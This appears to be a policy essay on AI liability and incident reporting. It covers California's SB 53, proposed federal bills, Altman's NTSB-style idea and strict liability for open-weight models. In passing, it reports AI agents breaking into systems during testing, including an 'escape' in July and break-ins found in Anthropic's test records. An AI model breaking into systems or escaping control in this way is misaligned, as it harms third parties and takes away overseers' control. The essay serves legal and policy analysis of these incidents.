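California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals mainly with disclosure. It requires AI companies with yearly revenue of at least $500 million to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law's text on Counsel Stack defines these as risks that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident can be a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but the death of one hospital patient would fall far below the threshold.

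Companies generally have 15 days to tell the state when unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over it causes harm, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Telling the state doesn't guarantee that the victim finds out. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian agency that its agent had broken in.

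OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for break-ins during training and testing, and to improve their security throughout development. These requirements would address escapes like the one in July much more directly than a published safety plan does. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of complying could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but accepted that the rules might still be necessary.

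In Congress, Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. Reports can provide evidence for a lawsuit, but they do not compensate anyone. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators had moved away from liability partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill.

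The SAFE AI Act would restore developers' liability for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. The bill would help Hugging Face a great deal, because OpenAI could no longer rely on its best defence under the CFAA, the lack of human intent.

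The draft would probably do less for the hospital, because the criminals intended the attack and the model did what they told it to do. A court might read "unintended" as anything the developer didn't intend, but that would make developers liable for nearly every crime committed with their models, and Congress would need to say so clearly. Most of the draft's measures would also take effect only after 18 months.

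Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

### Altman's liability proposal

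According to Infobae, Altman called for a liability framework in the Vanity Fair interview and praised the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American air accidents, as an example to learn from. The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, but it doesn't punish anyone. Federal law also keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that investigators can concentrate on preventing the next crash.

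Ramakrishnan warns that liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own test records, and that two of the victims had not noticed anything. A company that expected to be sued over what it found would have had a reason not to search. An AI version of the NTSB could ease this problem, because an independent investigator with the power to demand records would depend less on a company's willingness to search.

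Altman and Sanders agree that developers should answer for harm, and neither limits this to closed models. But Altman has not said whether victims should have to prove negligence, or whether a developer should pay when someone else misuses its published model. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published the reports could therefore avoid paying for the worst accidents even if it had been careless.

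Altman and Sanders also want liability for different purposes. Altman sees it as one of the rules under which companies could keep building and releasing models. Sanders wants companies to stop that work first, and under his bill people could go to prison for breaking the pause even if nobody gets hurt.

### Would strict liability end open release?

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even if it had been careful. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has proposed this for catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, so that victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. If strict liability also covered smaller harms, the family in the hospital case would not have to argue about what a careful developer should have done, but they would still have to link the model to the death.

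Supporters of open models can object that no sensible company would publish weights under such a rule, because it would be responsible for strangers it can't monitor or stop. During the debate over SB 1047, the Institute for Law & AI responded to the general worry about innovation by arguing that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. A model that does more good than harm should therefore still be worth releasing.

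That reply works better for closed models, whose developers can charge users enough to cover expected claims. With open models, strict liability can stop useful releases, while the present rules can encourage harmful ones. Suppose an open model brings $500 million in benefits, of which the developer earns only $20 million, and causes $50 million in harm. Society gains $450 million, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $30 million and wouldn't publish. If the harm were $600 million instead, society would lose $100 million, but a developer that wasn't liable would still earn $20 million by publishing.

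Limiting strict liability to catastrophes, as the Future of Life Institute suggests, would leave most open models unaffected and still give developers a strong reason to test the most dangerous ones before publishing them. Congress could also require insurance. Since 1957 the owners of American nuclear plants have had to carry such insurance, and they now share the cost of a large accident up to a legal limit. Insurers might refuse to cover a highly capable open-weight model because nobody can withdraw it, but their refusal would be a useful warning.
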